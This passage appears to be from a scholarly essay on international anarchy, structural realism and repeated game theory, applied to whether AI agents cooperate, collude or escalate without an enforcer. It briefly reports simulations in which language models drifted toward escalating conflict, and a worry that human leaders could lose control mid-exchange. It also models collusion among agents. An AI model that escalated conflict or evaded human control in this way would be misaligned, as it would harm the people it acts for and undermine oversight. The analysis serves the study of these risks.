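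Waltz used anarchy to explain why states with very different governments behave alike over long periods. He warned readers not to mistake his theory for a theory of foreign policy, which would explain what a particular state does. Jackson complains in *Analyticism* that most of the debate that followed consisted of attempts to turn it into one, by adding leaders' perceptions or domestic politics to predict what individual states would do.

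A theory judged by its usefulness must still be checked against evidence, and Waltz wanted theories to yield testable hypotheses. In 1979 he wrote that a system dominated by the United States and the Soviet Union was stable and likely to last. The Soviet Union broke up twelve years later. His forecast was about the whole system, so he could not blame its failure on readers who had asked too much of the theory. A defender can reply that the Soviet Union collapsed for domestic reasons, which the theory deliberately leaves out, but then the theory left out something that mattered to the outcome he was forecasting.

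### Whether anarchy explains anything

Alexander Wendt accepted that states live under anarchy but denied that self-help follows from it. In his view, states learn to treat one another as enemies, rivals or friends, and how they act under anarchy depends on which they have learned. He summed this up as "Anarchy is what states make of it." In his best-known example, five North Korean nuclear weapons worry the United States more than five hundred British ones, although no authority stands over any of the three countries.

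Robert Keohane kept Waltz's assumption of self-interested states under anarchy, but used game theory to show that they could still cooperate through institutions, for example by trading repeatedly under agreed rules. If he is right, Waltz's pessimism about cooperation doesn't follow from anarchy and self-interest alone.

Other critics questioned whether anarchy is all or nothing. In 1991 Helen Milner argued that scholars had drawn too sharp a contrast between politics within states and politics between them. She preferred to speak of degrees, because authority is patchy inside many countries and institutions have some influence between countries. David Lake tried to measure these degrees in *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009). He used signs such as the presence of American troops to estimate how much authority the United States had over other countries' security, and found that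 countries under more American authority spent a smaller share of their income on defence. Lake thinks these countries have traded some of their independence for protection. A structural realist could reply that relying on a strong ally is a cheap form of self-help, and defence budgets alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Jack Donnelly went furthest, holding (as Prichard reports) that anarchy is only the setting in which states act and has no effects of its own, so it can't explain even the balance of power. He wants scholars to go back to using the word in its everyday sense of disorder.

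Donnelly's conclusion is probably too strong. The absence of an enforcer does remove one thing that might have stopped a war. But Waltz treated anarchy among states as constant, and a constant can't explain why some pairs of states fight while others have been at peace for generations. The explanation has to include something that varies, such as power, geography, or what states expect of one another.

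### From persons to states

Structural realists often name Hobbes as an ancestor, as though states were large versions of his individuals. But Hobbes thought that hostility between sovereigns does not bring their subjects the misery of life without government, because rulers protect their subjects' industry. This is presumably why he never proposed a sovereign over the sovereigns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that citizens can feel fairly secure even if their states are not, as long as no war breaks out. It adds that Hobbes allowed for treaties and some rules between states, which Waltz and his followers sometimes overlook.

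Monthathip (2025), in *International anarchy*, objects to the comparison on historical grounds. Hobbes developed the state of nature in response to religious civil wars, to explain why subjects should obey a ruler, and scholars began to treat him as a major theorist of international politics only in the early 20th century. This history is a good reason to be careful about what Hobbes meant, but his argument may still apply to states even though he made it for another purpose.

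A better test is whether the new agents share the features of the original agents that the argument relies on. Hobbes's conclusion about misery depends on people being unable to keep what they produce while they are in danger. A state can post soldiers at the frontier while people plant and trade behind them, so the conclusion applies to states only when fighting reaches those people. His argument also depends on people being roughly equal, since even a strong person has to sleep and can be attacked then. States differ enormously in power, and France has no equivalent of sleep that would let Luxembourg threaten it.

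Waltz's conclusion needs less. It relies on the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe, so that they respond in kind and everyone may end up worse off. Clarkson lists four conditions that realists generally consider necessary for it:

- anarchy;
- the ability to attack;
- a desire to survive;
- uncertainty about what others intend.

None of these four conditions requires equality or misery. Small, large and rich states can all meet them, so rivalry may carry over from persons to states even though misery doesn't. Rivalry should not carry over where a condition isn't met. For example, two neighbours with good reason to trust each other don't meet the fourth, and, as expected, they don't have an arms race.

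Clarkson argues that even these conditions rest on further assumptions. In Rousseau's state of nature, people live scattered in the forest and hardly ever meet, so anarchy doesn't lead them to fight. Conflict begines after some catastrophe, such as a flood, has pushed them together and they have learned to think of themselves as having a future. Only then can they worry about what a neighbour might do next year. Rousseau was guessing about early humans, but his reasoning shows that the argument also requires regular contact and concern for the future. Both are easy to overlook in states, because governments deal with one another constantly and plan ahead, but anyone applying the argument to agents that might lack them needs to check.

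### AI agents as strategists

Williams died in 2003 and Waltz in 2013, so neither wrote about agents built on language models, and Rossi and Argenton's argument is only about human societies. Anyone who cites them to predict how AI agents will behave is making a new argument and has to show that the agents have the features that argument depends on.

*AI as Strategist* (Mazarr, 2026) comes closer to the subject, though its summary doesn't present the work as an application of structural realism. It imagines governments that let AI models guide their strategy, mostly against other governments' models. Realist reasoning about states extends fairly easily to these agents because they act for states. A model doesn't need its own drive to survive if it works for a government that has one, and that government also has the weapons and the rivals.

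To explore this future, Mazarr gave strategic scenarios to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, had them respond to one another's moves, and discussed the results with them. He concludes that such models might trade dozens of moves a day, constantly probing for advantage, and that even models aware of the risk of escalation could be drawn towards conflict. He worries most about speed, because leaders might be afraid to take back control from a model in the middle of an exchange too fast for them to follow.

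Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal, since it comes from a few scenarios and a few models. Other researchers have run simulated crises between language models more systematically. But more scenarios of the same kind would not show that anarchy produced the spirals. To show that, he would have to run the same scenarios with an authority able to enforce a settlement and see whether the models still escalated. If they did, the cause would more likely be the models or how he described the crisis to them.

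## Checking which game has been assumed

States without a common authority have both fought and cooperated. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) lists wars and alliances, arms races and arms control, trade wars and tariff truces. So to get a prediction from a game without an authority, a modeller also has to specify the payoffs, the horizon (how long the players expect to go on meeting) and the players' beliefs about one another. Changing any of these can turn a model that predicts conflict into one that allows peace.

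### When the same players meet again

In the opening section's web-service game, an agent gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Game theorists label these payoffs T, R, P and S, respectively. In a single round, both agents defect.

Now suppose the same two agents meet repeatedly and don't know which round will be the last. Each has a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1, so that a point in the next round is worth δ points now. It can stand for impatience, for the chance that there will be another round, or for the two multiplied together. Each agent cooperates until the other defects, and from then on defects for good. An agent can compare two totals:

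- If it keeps cooperating, it gets R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ).
- If it defects now, it gets T once and P in every later round, which adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs, the threshold discount factor is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. At 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 5.25, so the threat of punishment does not deter defection.

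A milder strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. *The possibility of cooperation* (Taylor, 1987) derives the same threshold for an agent that considers switching from tit-for-tat to constant defection. But tit-for-tat resumes cooperating after the other player does, so an agent can also alternate between defecting and cooperating, collecting 5 and 0 in turn. Steady cooperation beats that pattern only if δ is at least 2/3.

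This cooperation breaks down if the agents know which round is last. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both agents defect there. Their choices in the round before then can't affect the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Taylor also shows that constant mutual defection is an equilibrium however patient the agents are, since no agent gains by being the only one to cooperate.

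### The folk theorem

The folk theorem extends this result to a wide range of outcomes. Any pair of average payoffs that the players could reach by some pattern of play can arise in equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than they could secure whatever the other did and that both are patient enough.

An agent in the web-service game can guarantee itself an average payoff of at least 1 by always defecting, so any achievable pair of averages qualifies if both are above 1. For example, if B cooperates in every round while A defects in every second round, A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. B keeps cooperating because A threatens to defect permanently if B stops, which would leave B with 1. At a discount factor of 0.9, neither agent gains by departing from this pattern.

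This breadth is a serious problem for the modeller. Rasmusen (1992) shows that almost any behaviour over a finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game is consistent with even "perfect" equilibrium, which allows only threats that players would actually carry out. A log of a thousand rounds could therefore provide little evidence against the model, whatever the log contained. Showing that cooperation is an equilibrium establishes that it can last once it is under way. To predict cooperation, a modeller would also need to explain how agents would reach that equilibrium rather than another.

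### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod thought earlier research had failed to show how to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma well, so he held a competition. In 1979 he collected 14 computer programs from researchers who had studied the game. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself, and against a program that moved at random. A program could score 5, 3, 1 or 0 points in each round, and the highest total won.

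Tit-for-tat was the simplest entry and came first, averaging 504 points a match. Two programs would have scored 600 each if both had always cooperated, and 200 each if both had always defected. The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning they never defected first. Axelrod then published the results and ran a second tournament with 63 programs and a match length the entrants didn't know. Tit-for-tat won again, and he credited its success to being nice, quick to retaliate, forgiving and easy to understand.

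Many readers concluded that tit-for-tat was good advice for life in general. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, tested this by rearranging the first tournament. They split the 15 programs into three groups of five and sent each group's winner to a final. Across all 756,756 possible groupings, tit-for-tat won 11 per cent of the finals, while the original runner-up won 30 per cent. When they matched only the eight nice programs, tit-for-tat tied for last. It had won the original tournament largely because of how two weaker programs, which Axelrod called kingmakers, scored against the leaders.

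Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by matches won, and tit-for-tat came last with none, since it can never outscore its opponent. This criticism is weaker than the one about format. Counting wins makes the game zero-sum, but the prisoner's dilemma is interesting because both players can gain or lose together.

Their point about payoffs is stronger. They cite an older experiment in which people played seven versions of the prisoner's dilemma and cooperated between 26.8 and 77.4 per cent of the time. The least cooperative version had payoffs of 50, 1, −1 and −50. By the formula above, a threat of permanent defection sustains cooperation in that version only if δ is at least 49/51, or about 0.96, which is far more patience than some other prisoner's dilemmas require.

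The code for the second tournament's entries survives, and Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, used it to rerun the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the runs. A similar but more elaborate strategy by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original tournament, won 31 per cent, so Axelrod might have announced a different winner if the random numbers had been different.

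Knight and colleagues then changed the conditions:

- **Newcomers:** they added up to four programs from a library of 209. Tit-for-tat still won between 61 and 85 per cent of the time.
- **Errors:** they gave each move a 1 per cent chance of flipping. Borufsen's program came tenth among the original entries and tit-for-tat finished below it. (When two copies of tit-for-tat meet, one accidental defection makes them take turns punishing each other until another accident intervenes.)
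- **A different field:** they ran all 272 programs together. The best of Axelrod's entries was Borufsen's, in sixteenth place. Researchers had used machine learning to train eleven of the fifteen above it.

The error test is a little unfair, as Knight and colleagues acknowledge, because the entrants would have designed for errors if they had known about them. In *A new preprint*, Knight (2025) attributes the first result not to tit-for-tat's general strength but to a field that suited it so well that a few newcomers couldn't change the outcome. Entrants to the second tournament had read about the first, and many wrote programs that would cooperate with tit-for-tat. Knight concludes that generalising from the tournament is a mistake, which seems right for the ranking of strategies. The narrower finding, that programs written to score well for themselves can sustain cooperation with no one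 enforcing it, has held up in the reruns.

### Taylor's case against the need for a state

Taylor had first used the repeated game for a political purpose in 1976, in the first edition of his book, to attack what he considered the most persuasive justification of the state, which he traced to Hobbes. A public good, such as peace or clean air, benefits people whether or not they helped provide it. Each person is therefore tempted to leave the work to others, which is supposed to show that only a state can get it done.

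Taylor replied that this argument treats a recurring choice as if people made it once. Every year a whaling fleet decides how many whales to take, and every day people decide whether to refrain from robbery. When choices recur, each person can cooperate as long as others do, and under the right conditions this is an equilibrium even among people who care only about themselves.

The argument refutes the claim that self-interested people can never provide public goods without a state. It doesn't show that they will, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium. In the 1987 edition, Taylor offered his remarks on anarchy "less confidently" and singled out group size as an obstacle, since conditional cooperation gets harder as groups grow. One reason is that larger groups are more likely to include someone who fails to cooperate by accident. If each member does so 1 per cent of the time, two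 members both cooperate in 98 per cent of rounds, but fifty members all cooperate in only about 60 per cent. If members cooperated only when everybody else had, cooperation would soon collapse in the larger group.

Taylor also doubted that the prisoner's dilemma was the right starting point. He argued that many public goods problems look more like Chicken, in which each side would rather do the job alone than see it left undone, or like an assurance game.

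### The assurance game

Suppose two firms' agents can pool their records of fraudulent accounts through a matching tool that needs both sets. If only one agent shares its records, neither benefits, and the one that shared has exposed its data.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A withholds** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

This game is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a deer together or a hare alone. Each player does best by matching the other's choice, so nobody is tempted to exploit a cooperator. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both players share and one where both withhold.

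Which outcome the agents reach depends on how much they trust each other. If A thinks B will share with probability p, sharing has an expected value of 4p for A and withholding is worth 3, so A should share only if p is at least 0.75. Two agents that both want to share will both withhold if each is only 70 per cent sure that the other will share.

A message channel may be enough to get both agents to share in the assurance game, while the prisoner's dilemma would need a fine. A promise to share is not credible in the prisoner's dilemma, because a defector gains from the other's trust. In the assurance game, an agent that plans to withhold gets 3 whatever the other does, so it gains nothing by lying about its plans. If A can share first and let B see it, B will share too.

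Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose two agents in the web-service game choose once between constant defection and cooperating until the other defects. At a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are 30 each if both choose conditional cooperation and 10 each if both choose defection. If they choose differently, the defector gets 14 and the cooperator 9. Trying cooperation is then worthwhile for an agent that sees only about a 6 per cent chance of the other doing the same. At a discount factor of 0.6, the chance must be 50 per cent. Calling a situation a prisoner's dilemma therefore tells the reader little about it unless the modeller also gives the horizon.

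### Doubt about the other's type

So far both agents have known each other's payoffs. Now suppose that some agents are aggressors, which always withhold because their owners sell whatever data they receive. A peaceful agent has the payoffs in the table above but can't tell whether the other agent is an aggressor. If it thinks the other is an aggressor with probability q, and expects every peaceful agent to share, then sharing is worth 4(1 − q). That is less than the 3 it gets from withholding whenever q is above 0.25. So two peaceful agents can both refuse to share if each thinks there is slightly more than a 25 per cent chance that the other is an aggressor.

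Fewer aggressors may be enough to prevent all sharing if peaceful agents differ in how cautious they are. Suppose 20 per cent of agents are aggressors and everyone knows it. Ordinary peaceful agents can still share, because they need to be only 75 per cent confident that the other agent will share, and they can be 80 per cent confident. Now suppose 10 per cent of the population are peaceful but need to be 85 per cent confident. These cautious agents will never share, since at most 80 per cent of agents will. That leaves at most 70 per cent who might share, which is too few for the ordinary agents, so they withhold too. Universal refusal is then the only equilibrium, although 80 per cent of the agents would have preferred to share with one another.

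### Which game Hobbes described

Scholars of Hobbes have disagreed for decades about which of these games his state of nature is. John Rawls and David Gauthier took it to be a one-round prisoner's dilemma, and Gauthier compared it to the problem of getting rival countries to disarm. Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, object that everyone in that game prefers attacking a peaceful neighbour to living in peace with one. But Hobbes says some people would be content "within modest bounds" and attack only out of fear. Fear plays no part in a prisoner's dilemma, since defecting is best whatever the other player does.

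Gregory Kavka preferred the repeated game, which lets players build reputations. If they know the number of rounds, however, reasoning backward from the last one leads them to defect in every round. Jean Hampton let the game run indefinitely, so that far-sighted people could cooperate, and blamed war on short-sighted people who fail to see that they will meet again. On her reading, war starts with a mistake, whereas Hobbes thought that striking first was reasonable.

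Michael Moehler proposed the assurance game as a model of Hobbes's state of nature in 2009. Hobbes's second law of nature tells people to give up their right to everything if others will do the same, and his third tells them to keep their agreements. Moehler took the separation of these laws to mean that people in the state of nature need only be sure of one another, and that the temptation to cheat arises after they have formed a society. Schaefer and Sohn agree that trust is central, but reply that Hobbes also describes people who enjoy conquest, and that the assurance game can't show that war is inevitable because peace is one of its equilibria.

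Later models add uncertainty about what kind of person each player is facing. Chung (2015), in *Hobbes's State of Nature*, shows that this uncertainty can lead to war even when most people would prefer peace. According to Schaefer and Sohn, his result requires either a substantial share of aggressors or people who value their own lives so highly that they refuse even the slightest risk. Peter Vanderschraaf had earlier simulated people with varied preferences who learn from experience. His population stayed at peace without aggressors, but any number of them, however small, led to war. In Schaefer and Sohn's own model, people vary in how much they care about doing better than others. Trust breaks down and war follows even without aggressors.

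Schaefer and Sohn require a good model of Hobbes to have war as its only equilibrium, because Hobbes claimed to have deduced war. That is a fair test of an interpretation but a bad way to choose a model for making predictions, since a modeller who rejects every game that allows peace will end up with one that rules it out. The fact that such a model reproduces Hobbes's conclusion is therefore no reason to expect war among real people or software agents.

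Hoekstra explains why repetition may not lead to cooperation in Hobbes's condition. Reciprocity has to start with encounters where little is at stake, so that each side can risk testing the other. If an encounter can kill, someone who cooperates first may not live to see a second round, and someone who kills a rival has removed a future danger. The discount factor δ includes the chance of meeting again, so if an encounter has a 60 per cent chance of being the last, δ is at most 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5 for the web-service payoffs. The threat of lasting retaliation also doesn't deter a killer unless the victim's friends or relatives will carry it out. Hoekstra makes the same point about reassurance, citing Hobbes's warning that a person who lays down arms alone makes himself prey.

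### When the players are AI agents

The standard games assume players with memory, the ability to recognise one another, and settled preferences. AI agents may lack any of these, and they have some features that people don't. Someone applying a game to AI agents should check at least the following points.

Two agents may run on the same language model, as they did in Anthropic's office marketplace. If two copies were certain to make the same move, they would either both cooperate and get 3 each or both defect and get 1 each. Some philosophers conclude that a copy should cooperate even in a single round. Others reply that one copy's choice can't cause the other's, so defecting still gives a higher payoff. On the first view, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating has the higher expected payoff if the copies match more than 5/7 of the time, or about 71 per cent. Different instructions or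 random variation in the models' output could easily bring the rate below that, so the modeller would have to measure it.

An agent that starts each session with no memory can't punish anyone for what happened in the last one, so two firms may trade for years while their agents play a single-round game each time. Suppose the record of a defection survives from one round to the next with probability r, and the agents resume cooperating once it is lost. For the same payoffs, the condition for cooperation then becomes δr ≥ 0.5. If δ is 0.9 and r is 0.5, the product is 0.45, and the threat of punishment is too weak to sustain cooperation. Cooperation therefore depends as much on what the harness stores as on how long the firms expect to do business.

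Fast play should push the discount factor towards 1 and favour cooperation, because a payoff one second away is worth almost as much as a payoff now. But speed also lets an agent defect many times before anyone notices. If detection takes k rounds, the condition for cooperation becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5. Even at a discount factor of 0.99, an agent gains by defecting if it goes unnoticed for 69 rounds, which might last less than a second. The horizon also needs checking, because many automated jobs have a known last step.

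*Uncertain identity.* A threat to stop cooperating with a player works only if that player can't come back under another name. On Moltbook, the discussion site for agents, one person can run many accounts, so agents there can't assume that a new account is a new player. Treating all newcomers with suspicion would also shut out the honest ones, and in the assurance game a doubt of just over 25 per cent is enough to end cooperation.

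*Goals set by users.* Hobbes could argue from motives he thought most people shared, but the same AI product may negotiate generously for one user and ruthlessly for the next because their instructions differ. Knowing which model an agent runs on therefore isn't enough to determine its type. It also isn't obvious whose payoffs belong in the table. The user may care about next year's business but have told the agent only to get the best price today, and the model's training may lead it to do something that serves neither aim. If the user would have to pay damages for what the agent does, the payoffs include a court-enforced penalty, and the agents are no longer playing under anarchy.

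## Matching the claim to what the model can support

How much we can learn about deployed agents from a plausible game depends on the kind of claim we want to support. A model that is adequate for one kind can be nearly useless for another. The table lists six kinds of claim, each with an example and the evidence it needs besides the model.

| Claim | Example about AI agents | Evidence needed beyond the model |
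|---|---|---|
| An outcome is possible | Two agents can keep cooperating although nobody enforces it. | None, for the agents in the model. For deployed agents, evidence that they can do what the model's agents did, such as remember earlier rounds. |
| A mechanism would produce it | The threat of retaliation would stop agents from flooding a shared web service. | Evidence that deployed agents have the working parts, such as memory and a way to recognise one another, and that cooperation stops when someone removes a part. |
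| A bound holds for every system of a class | No two agents with the web-service payoffs can sustain constant cooperation if the discount factor is below 0.5. | Evidence that the deployed agents belong to the class. |
| A change pushes in a certain direction | Longer records of past dealings make cooperation more likely. | A comparison in the field, or evidence that longer records change nothing else that matters. |
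| An outcome has a certain probability | Agents will collude in 40 per cent of online markets next year. | Observed frequencies from a representative sample of markets. |
| An institution is justified | A public body should license agents that trade. | Forecasts with and without the body, its costs, the alternatives, and a moral principle for weighing them. |

A proof can establish a bound without any data. In the web-service game, other agents cannot hold a defector below 1 point a round, because it can get at least that much by continuing to defect. Permanent defection is therefore the harshest possible punishment, and if the threat of it is too weak to deter an agent, every other threat is too. But the proof covers only agents that choose whatever earns them the most points. A language model trained to be helpful might keep cooperating at a discount factor of 0.2, which would not contradict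 the proof because such a model is not that kind of agent.

Even a claim about only the direction of an effect can fail when one change influences the outcome in two opposing ways. Longer records strengthen the threat of retaliation, but they also make accidents more damaging if agents never forgive. If each of two agents defects by accident in 1 per cent of rounds, they have only about a 13 per cent chance of getting through 100 rounds without an accident. With a permanent record and no forgiveness, the first accident ends their cooperation. Whether longer records help therefore depends on how often agents make mistakes and how they respond to them.

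Probabilities need the most care, because a simulation produces numbers that look like forecasts. Suppose agents collude in 40 of 100 simulated markets, each with two sellers, and the same rate holds for real two-seller markets, which make up only a tenth of all real markets. If we know nothing about the rest, the overall rate could be anywhere from 4 to 94 per cent, and running the simulation another thousand times wouldn't narrow that range.

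### Credible worlds

In *Credible Worlds*, Sugden (2000) asks how economic models with plainly false assumptions can teach us about real markets and cities. He examines two models he admires, the first of which is George Akerlof's 1970 model of used cars. The model measures each car's quality in money, with all values between zero and some maximum equally likely. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. Only a car's owner knows its quality.

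At a price p, owners keep the cars that are worth more than p to them. The average car on sale therefore has a quality of p/2 and is worth 3p/4 to a buyer. No buyer will pay p, whatever p is. Nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. If neither side knows the quality, trade goes ahead.

The other model is Thomas Schelling's, in which coins on a board stand for two groups of residents. A coin moves if fewer than, say, a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. Sharply segregated areas form even though no coin needs to be in the majority.

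Sugden points out that what either author proves is only a theorem about an imaginary place. To apply it to real markets or cities, a reader has to make an inductive leap, which Sugden thinks can take three forms:

- **Explanation:** a factor causes a result in the model, and both occur in the world, so the factor probably causes the result there too.
- **Prediction:** a factor causes a result in the model, and the factor occurs in the world, so the result probably occurs there too.
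- **Abduction:** a factor causes a result in the model, and the result occurs in the world, so the factor is probably at work there.

Someone who infers that deployed agents will fight because they have no common authority is predicting an effect from a cause. Inferring collusion because agents' prices stay high is abduction, which means reasoning from an effect back to a likely cause. It is risky here because rising costs would also keep prices high.

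Sugden thinks we can make these leaps with more confidence when the model describes a world that could be real. He compares a good model to a realistic novel, whose characters are invented but behave as such people would. A model's assumptions should fit together and fit what we know about causes in the real world. He admits he can't fully say what makes a model credible.

This standard is harder to apply to AI agents. Readers can tell when a fictional estate agent acts out of character because they are familiar with people, but they have much less experience of software agents and may judge them by human standards. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) cites a review by Larooij and colleagues in which 22 of 35 papers on social simulations with language models relied mainly on "believability", typically by having human or AI judges decide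 whether the output looks realistic. That is a weaker test than Sugden's, because a conversation can look realistic whatever produced it.

### Results that depend on the model's structure

*Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms* (Sugden, 2009) compares Sugden's own view with a rival one, that models isolate what a single cause is capable of doing. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has done much to develop this rival view, but she doubts that most economic models achieve such isolation. When Galileo rolled balls down smooth slopes, he reduced friction so that he could see the effect of gravity. Economists have few general principles to work from, so they add assumptions about the number of traders, what each one knows and when they act. These assumptions supply the structure the modeller needs to derive a result, rather than removing disturbances as a smooth slope does, and the result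 may hold only for that structure.

In Akerlof's market, the complete collapse of trade depends on numerical assumptions, such as that cars are worth exactly 50 per cent more to buyers than to owners. Sugden says we should not object to that assumption, but changing it can restore trade. If buyers valued cars at two and a half times their quality instead of one and a half, the average car on sale at price p would be worth 5p/4 to them, so they would buy. They would also buy if the valuations stayed the same but quality ranged from 1 to 2 instead of starting at zero. At a price of 2, every owner would then sell, and the average car would be worth 2.25 to a buyer. In both versions every car can be sold, although owners still know more than buyers. A weaker claim holds in both, that buyers' ignorance never increases trade.

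Robustness analysis is a way to look for such dependence. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If the models give the same result, it is less likely to come from any one simplification. Michael Weisberg later set out the method in more detail. The modeller finds a result that varied models share, identifies the structure they have in common, and states that this structure will produce the result, other things being equal. The modeller then looks for the conditions under which the structure no longer produces it.

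Sugden accepts robustness as a reason to extend a result from one model to others, but points out that this reasoning "remains in the world of models". Suppose in fifty different repeated games, patient agents can sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate. If all fifty games assume that the agents remember earlier rounds, the shared result is no evidence about deployed agents that start each session with no memory. The same limit applies when researchers reword the prompts in a language-model simulation and get the same result each time.

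### Minimal models

Some philosophers think a model can be informative even if it doesn't resemble anything real. In *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally* (2013), Till Grüne-Yanoff distinguishes five kinds of learning from models that describe merely possible processes. His best-known claim is that studying a "minimal model", which has no similarity to a real target, can justify changing how confident we are that something is necessary or impossible. A standard example is Schelling's checkerboard model, in which mild preferences about neighbors can produce segregation. Anyone who believed that only strong prejudice could segregate a city should be less sure after seeing this result.

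Fumagalli (2016), in *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models*, replies that the defenders of this view haven't explained which features of a minimal model justify the change in belief. If the board has nothing in common with a city, it is hard to see why the coins should affect our beliefs about cities. We could add that real residents also have mild preferences and move when they are unhappy, but then we would be relying on facts about residents. In *No Learning from Minimal Models*, Fumagalli allows that we can learn about the world from a model supplemented with such facts. Fumagalli and Grüne-Yanoff disagree less than their titles suggest, since Grüne-Yanoff also grants that a minimal model can't support a hypothesis about a particular real situation without empirical information.

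Who is right depends on whether the claim is that cooperation without an enforcer is logically impossible or that particular systems can't achieve it. Taylor's repeated game refutes the claim that self-interest logically rules out such cooperation. It needs no data to do this, because one consistent counterexample is enough. The claim that the shopping agents now on sale can't cooperate without an enforcer is about particular products, so the game counts against it only if those products can remember and retaliate. Fumagalli's objection applies to this second kind of claim.

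### The trench truces

In *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, Northcott and Alexandrova (2015) report that scholars have published almost 16,000 articles about the prisoner's dilemma since 1960. They found few that apply it carefully to events outside the laboratory, so they examined the most famous one that does, Axelrod's account of truces in the First World War.

Soldiers on the Western Front often reached informal truces with the enemy, some lasting only through mealtimes, despite constant pressure from their commanders. Axelrod explained this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which both sides played something like tit-for-tat, and many details fit:

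- Soldiers retaliated when the other side broke a truce, but only on a limited scale.
- They showed how well they could shoot by hitting targets such as an empty barn.
- Experienced soldiers taught newcomers the local rules, so truces outlasted the men who had made them.
- Truces collapsed after headquarters began ordering frequent raids. Soldiers couldn't fake a raid, because headquarters expected prisoners or casualties as proof.

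Northcott and Alexandrova compare this account with Axelrod's own source, a 1980 history by Tony Ashworth. Ashworth estimated that truces existed only about a quarter of the time. Axelrod's model doesn't explain why there was no truce the rest of the time. Ashworth found that truces formed overwhelmingly between non-elite units, whose attitudes and incentives differed from those of elite ones. Two players of tit-for-tat would never break a truce, but real breaches were common, and soldiers typically retaliated about three times as hard. Soldiers also came to see keeping a truce as a moral duty, which made truces more stable. Axelrod acknowledged this and suggested that a theorist might represent it by changing the payoffs, which could make it a different game. The model also leaves out how truces began.

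Axelrod's payoffs may have been wrong. Andrew Gelman, writing for Good Authority, argues that holding fire was immediately safer for the soldiers, and that commanders had to manipulate the situation to make them shoot. If so, the soldiers had no temptation to defect and weren't in a prisoner's dilemma. Truces are consistent with both games, so they don't show which one the soldiers were playing. A better test would be whether units broke the truce when they were about to leave the area for good, because they would have a reason to do so in Axelrod's game but not in Gelman's.

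Northcott and Alexandrova conclude that the model neither explained the truces nor helped anyone find the explanation. Ashworth's history already explained them, and the soldiers themselves understood reciprocity. One soldier wrote a short story in which British troops are ordered to raid the German trenches and bring back a prisoner or a corpse. The Germans offer them the body of a man who has just died if they call off the raid and bury him decently.

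A defender can reply that even if the model can't predict where truces would form, it may explain why they lasted, and the raids are good evidence for that. But Axelrod worked out his explanation after the event, so the raids don't count as a successful prediction. A defender can also argue that the game is useful for suggesting research even when it explains nothing. Northcott and Alexandrova accept that it has sometimes done so, for instance in work on how entrepreneurs deal with their investors, but think the trench case shows how easily people overstate this benefit.

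That argument seems to me the best defence of such models, and it is stronger for AI agents than for soldiers. Ashworth had letters, archives and interviews with veterans, so he could learn what mattered without a game. Someone writing rules for agents that haven't yet met has no such records, but can at least use the game to work out what to ask, such as whether the agents will meet again and whether they can detect a breach. The resulting list of questions can still be incomplete. It mattered in the trenches which units were elite, and nobody would have learned to ask about that from the prisoner's dilemma.

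### Two readings of a model of AI agents

Modellers of AI agents, like interpreters of Hobbes, must choose whether to treat the absence of authority as hypothetical. If they do, they suppose that certain agents have no authority above them and work out what follows. Such a model can show that an outcome is possible or clarify a concept, for example by showing that the same payoffs can describe welcome cooperation or harmful collusion. It can't support a forecast, or justify a rule by the harm the rule would prevent, because nothing connects the supposed agents to real ones.

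The hypothetical reading is still a reasonable choice despite these limits. It lets people reason about agents that nobody has built yet, and it opens every assumption to criticism. It can also expose a bad argument. If a company claims that its agents can't collude because they never exchange messages, a model in which agents collude without messages shows that the conclusion doesn't follow, so the company would have to give another reason.

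On the empirical reading, the model describes a condition that some agents are in, so observations of those agents can count against it. Modellers who choose this reading risk being proved wrong, but they can support much more, because they can test their forecasts and correct the model when it fails. They can also use partial cases, since agents on a loosely run platform may show what happens as authority weakens. The main difficulty is that companies keep replacing the AI models inside their agents, so a careful study of last year's agents may not apply to this year's. Modellers therefore have to keep collecting data to support their forecasts.

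Some authors defend a model as hypothetical and then use it as if it were empirical. Zhao and colleagues describe this in research on language-model simulations, where most of the agents stand in for people. They rank simulations from 0 to 3. At level 0, researchers build a sandbox, and at level 1 they reproduce a defined pattern. At level 2 they also propose which parts of the simulation correspond to real causes, and at level 3 they offer evidence for this. Zhao and colleagues complain that researchers check only whether a simulation reproduces a pattern, then use it to test interventions as though they had identified the causes.

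Their own running example shows how easily this happens. Imaginary researchers adjust a simulated social network until its language-model agents produce polarised discussion, which human judges rate as believable. This is a level 1 simulation. Zhao and colleagues rightly say it shows that polarisation can emerge among such agents, but they add that it "could be used to forecast polarization on platforms with similar features". At this stage nobody has compared the simulation with a real platform, and the researchers adjusted it to produce polarisation. Perhaps "platforms" means only other simulated ones. Zhao and colleagues also write elsewhere that predictions generally need checking against observed outcomes, so the sentence is probably loose wording rather than their considered view. Still, it moves from what can happen to what will happen without any new evidence.

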